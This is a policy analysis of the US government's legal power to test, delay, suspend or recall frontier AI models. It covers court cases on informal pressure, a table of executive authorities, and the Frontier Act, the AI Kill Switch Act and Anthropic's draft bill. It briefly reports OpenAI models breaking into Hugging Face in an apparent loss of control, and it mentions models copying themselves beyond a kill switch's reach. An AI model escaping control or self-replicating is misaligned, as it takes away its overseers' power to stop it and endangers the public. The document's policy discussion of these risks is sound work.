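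In 2024 the Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unlawful if true. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts commonly consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company took the official's words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

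A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court held that two states and several social media users lacked standing to sue federal officials for allegedly pressuring platforms to remove posts. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating content, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals or would cause more. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

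The request to delay GPT-5.6 would be a difficult case under these rulings. The two White House offices that made the request do not license AI companies, and nobody has reported that they threatened OpenAI. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the release with OpenAI's chief executive soon after his letter to Anthropic, and OpenAI accepted a limit it disliked. A court would want to know what officials said in those conversations, which the public record does not show. A developer challenging a later request could also cite the BIS chief's July testimony about his agency's tools, which comes closer to a threat than anything reported about the request to OpenAI.

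OpenAI could easily show that the delay affected it, but it has shown no wish to sue. A customer would face the causation problem from *Murthy*, because OpenAI might have limited the launch for its own reasons. Proof that officials had removed the customer's name from a list would largely solve that problem.

All of this assumes that releasing a model, or letting people read its answers, is protected speech. If it isn't, these cases do not apply, and a company would have to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers. That argument works against a formal letter like the one Anthropic received, but is much weaker against a polite request, because a court may find no official decision to set aside.

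### What each authority could do

The table assumes that an American developer wants to release a hosted model in the United States, except in cells that mention adversaries' models. Many entries are predictions because courts have ruled on few of these powers as applied to AI.

| Authority | Report | Test | Delay | Block | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's own powers, without a statute | No | With consent | No | No, except perhaps during an attack | No, except perhaps during an attack |
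| DPA survey power | Yes, though the scope is open to dispute | Existing results only | No | No | No |
| DPA production powers | No | Perhaps, through an order for access | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| IEEPA | On foreign dealings | No | Foreign users only | Foreign users only | Foreign users only |
| Executive Order 13873 | Adversaries' models only | No | Adversaries' models only | Adversaries' models only | Adversaries' models only, and not downloaded copies |
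| Export Control Reform Act | On exports | As a condition of a license | Foreign users only, and disputed | Foreign users only, and disputed | Foreign users only, and disputed |
| Contract powers | As a contract term | As a contract term | By agreement | Government use only | Government use only |
| Informal request | With consent | With consent | With consent, as with GPT-5.6 | With consent | With consent, which Anthropic refused |

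## Bills that would give the executive power to test or block models

Congress could write the power to stop a frontier model into a statute, which would settle most of the doubts about who holds it, though the First Amendment would still limit that power. In 2026 members of both parties introduced bills to do this, and Anthropic circulated its own draft. None of the main proposals would make a company wait for an official to approve each new model. They differ most over who could stop a dangerous model and how much they would have to prove.

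Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July. By autumn it was the main AI safety bill before Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support the bill.

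The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), comes closest to a compulsory government test before release because it would require models to be submitted to the Energy Department. The program's stated purpose is to supply Congress with data for later oversight, so the bill is more a testing law than a licensing law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar program in a draft Senate bill that also covers children's online safety.

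| Proposal | What officials learn about a model | Who can stop it | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Results of federal tests before sale | A developer may not sell a model without submitting it | None |
| Frontier Act | Reports from licensed evaluators of the largest developers, at least every six months | The commerce secretary | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
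| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers' reports of serious incidents | The homeland security secretary | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators' warnings of imminent risk | A federal court, if Commerce asks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

### The Frontier Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. It adds later retraining to the original run, which BIS's 2024 proposal did not. What a developer has to do depends on its revenue and AI spending over the past three years:

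- Any developer of a frontier model has to publish a report on the model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the day it releases the model. It also has to tell Commerce about a serious safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, also has to publish rules for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and hire an outside auditor every year.
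- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also has to give a licensed evaluator continuing access to its records, staff and systems.

The evaluator judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The assessment includes models that the developer uses only internally, which the Trump administration's framework seems not to cover. The evaluator must report every six months, regardless of when the developer releases models, so a model released in February might not be covered until July. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment at any time.

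Commerce could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the act would not cover that model until Congress amended the law.

The act's one license-like requirement bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a yearly statement of its owners and contacts and paid a fee. This is closer to registering a company than to approving a product, because the act gives officials no grounds for rejecting a properly completed statement.

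Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order if he makes a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally he first has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip this if he explains in writing why there is no time. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. He has to show "adequate evidence" for the order, though he may choose the officer who hears the case. To keep the model suspended for longer, he needs a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on new findings.

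Courts cannot review an order until it is final, unless the developer raises a constitutional claim. The federal district court in Washington can then set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A company that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation carries up to 10 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for most other violations of the act is $1 million a day.

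These rules would have made the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 more orderly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to state his reasons, tell Anthropic what would get the order lifted and send Congress a copy within three days. But the shutdown lasted 19 days, and a provisional order can last more than twice as long, so it could still have ended before any judge looked at the evidence.

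Under the act, section 8 would also be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. Commerce therefore could not send another letter like the one in June because of such a risk, but it might still be able to send one for a different reason, such as use by a foreign military.

Anthropic's main defense of Fable was that rival models could find the same software flaws. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in a similar form from sources other than AI models, so this exclusion would not have covered that defense. The company would have had to rely on another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". Neither passage makes clear whether a model is less dangerous because its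 competitors are just as capable.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and civil rights, and their attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue for penalties. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced sets no end date for the override.

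### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act to make developers keep a working way to shut down their models. The homeland security secretary could order a developer to slow or stop a model after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

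The bill would generally apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and to models developed with at least $100 million of computing. Fines could reach $20 million a day. These figures come from a Politico story reproduced in *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. It is therefore mainly a recall power and does little to catch dangerous models before release. However, its trigger is much easier to meet than the Frontier Act's. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody but would probably count as a loss of control. The Frontier Act would have required OpenAI to report the attack, but Commerce could have suspended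 the models only if they threatened a catastrophe.

A shutdown order could not stop people from running copies of published weights. It also could not stop a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers, which is one of the accidents people most want a kill switch for.

### What the White House and the companies asked for

In March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House sent Congress recommendations for AI legislation. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and it advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring to rely on existing agencies and industry standards. It also asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies had the technical skill to understand frontier models, but it did not propose mandatory testing or a power to block releases. The Frontier Act includes the override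 that the White House requested, but it would also create an under secretary of commerce with the power to write rules.

In its June 2 policy paper, OpenAI went further than the White House. It asked Congress to require evaluations by CAISI but did not propose a power to block launches.

Eight days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that Trump's executive order should go further. He wanted mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also wanted governments to be able to block a release. Its accompanying proposal set a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Frontier Act's, and tied penalties to a company's revenue, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the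 power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. The company urged Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft kept the power to block models but gave it to judges. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

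Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Under the Frontier Act, by contrast, the secretary acts first and a court later asks only whether he acted reasonably and lawfully.

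Evaluators would register with Commerce and check developers' models and practices. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, the same deadline as in the Frontier Act. But evaluators could certify their own competence, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the Frontier Act in some respects, including its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

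The draft would override state laws on the same three subjects as the Frontier Act. Hashim says it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the criticism in a post quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would rewrite the section on state laws. He wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down.

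### One disputed test under three laws

These proposals differ most sharply in what happens while it is still unclear whether a model should be on the market. Under an approval law, like the drug-style review that Kevin Hassett proposed in May, the developer must satisfy the agency before releasing the model. Anthropic's draft allows release unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. The Frontier Act also allows release, but officials can suspend the model before they have fully proved their case.

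Three days before the launch of Kestrel, the imaginary model with unusual hacking ability, an outside evaluator reports that it took over a copy of a power company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The evaluator concludes that the risk is catastrophic and imminent. Kestrel's developer replies that the copy had no human defenders and that a rival's model, already on sale, does nearly as well.

| | Approval law | Frontier Act | Anthropic's draft |
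|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the evaluator reaches its conclusion | The agency withholds approval | The company can still launch | The company can still launch |
| Day 3: planned launch | Kestrel stays unreleased | The evaluator must have told Commerce, which can suspend Kestrel that day | The evaluator must have told Commerce, but Kestrel goes on sale unless a court has stopped it |
| Day 48: the evidence is still unclear | Kestrel stays unreleased | The suspension has lapsed unless Commerce has issued a final order | Kestrel is still on sale |
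| Who has to prove the case | The company | Commerce, first before an officer it may choose itself | Commerce, before a judge who decides afresh |

If the evaluator was wrong, the approval law keeps a useful tool from defenders until the dispute is settled, whereas Anthropic's draft does not. But the approval law also prevents an attack that the draft might allow if the evaluator was right. The Frontier Act limits both mistakes by giving Commerce 45 days to find better evidence, which should be enough time to repeat the test with defenders present.

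The choice matters most if Kestrel's developer plans to publish the weights, because even one day's delay in court could make the ruling useless. The Frontier Act allows a suspension before publication that also covers modified versions of the model, but the suspension binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them.

### Too weak, too strict or too easy to abuse

Safety groups directed most of their anger at Anthropic's draft. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is now. He objected that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. This omission could matter in a close case and would be easy to fix, although a judge deciding whether a model might kill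 50 people would surely consider that risk anyway.

Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the draft's procedure to how officials already handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent, so officials should be able to take the model down first and argue later. He also noted that workplace inspectors can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. Allowing a judge to issue a similar order within hours would address much of his objection, at least for hosted models.

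The self-certified evaluators are harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Frontier Act requires evaluators to be independent of the industry and lets Commerce revoke their licenses if models they verified turn out to be unsafe. But a developer would choose its own licensed evaluator, and people harmed by a model could sue the evaluator only for willful misconduct. The threat of losing a license would therefore have to be the main incentive for evaluators to audit rigorously.

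Cimino defended the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by saying it came from California law, but he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. The Frontier Act uses nearly the same figures, so the objection that the threshold is too high applies to both.

Opponents of licensing worry instead about harm to the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Obernolte answers that his bill concentrates on the largest developers and replaces a patchwork of state rules with one national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The text supports both points.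 It has no waiting period before release, and only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI would need a licensed evaluator. The bill would therefore be a poor way to shut out small competitors, which critics often suspect large companies of wanting to do.

The fear of political abuse is better founded, because Commerce has already shut down one company's models without publishing its evidence. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a capricious government. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision. He would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security, whom he would also appoint, but could ignore the advice. An administration that disliked a developer could suspend its newest model for weeks on a preliminary finding.

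Supporters of a blocking power can reply that officials already block models with fewer limits. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but would still prefer a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court. The Frontier Act would give companies only part of that, since they could not go to court until there was a final order. But the secretary could not reissue a lapsed provisional order without materially different facts.

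It is less clear how much protection Anthropic's draft would offer. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. If he is right, Commerce could send another letter like the one in June without going to a judge.

### After the midterms

The bills had attracted attention but few votes before the November elections. Warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI revived interest in September, and Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The House then left for a six-week recess. LegiScan's *FRONTIER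 Act* entry listed that bill as still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. According to sources quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Congress had not passed it by early December.

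Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Even before any bill passes, a committee could subpoena the review framework that the administration has refused to release. Lieu had already urged Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

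Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Frontier Act is the most likely starting point because it has a complete text and support from both parties. It lacks government testing, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could supply. Overriding state laws will probably be the hardest part to agree on. Trahan accepted the override while Republicans controlled the House, and Democrats now have less reason to, especially if states soon pass stronger laws, as Hashim expects. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so some Republicans will still have to agree.

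Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but noted that the president would still have to sign it. The Frontier Act would preempt state laws, as Trump has asked, but it would also impose regulation he has called unnecessary and take away much of his administration's freedom to stop models as it did in June.
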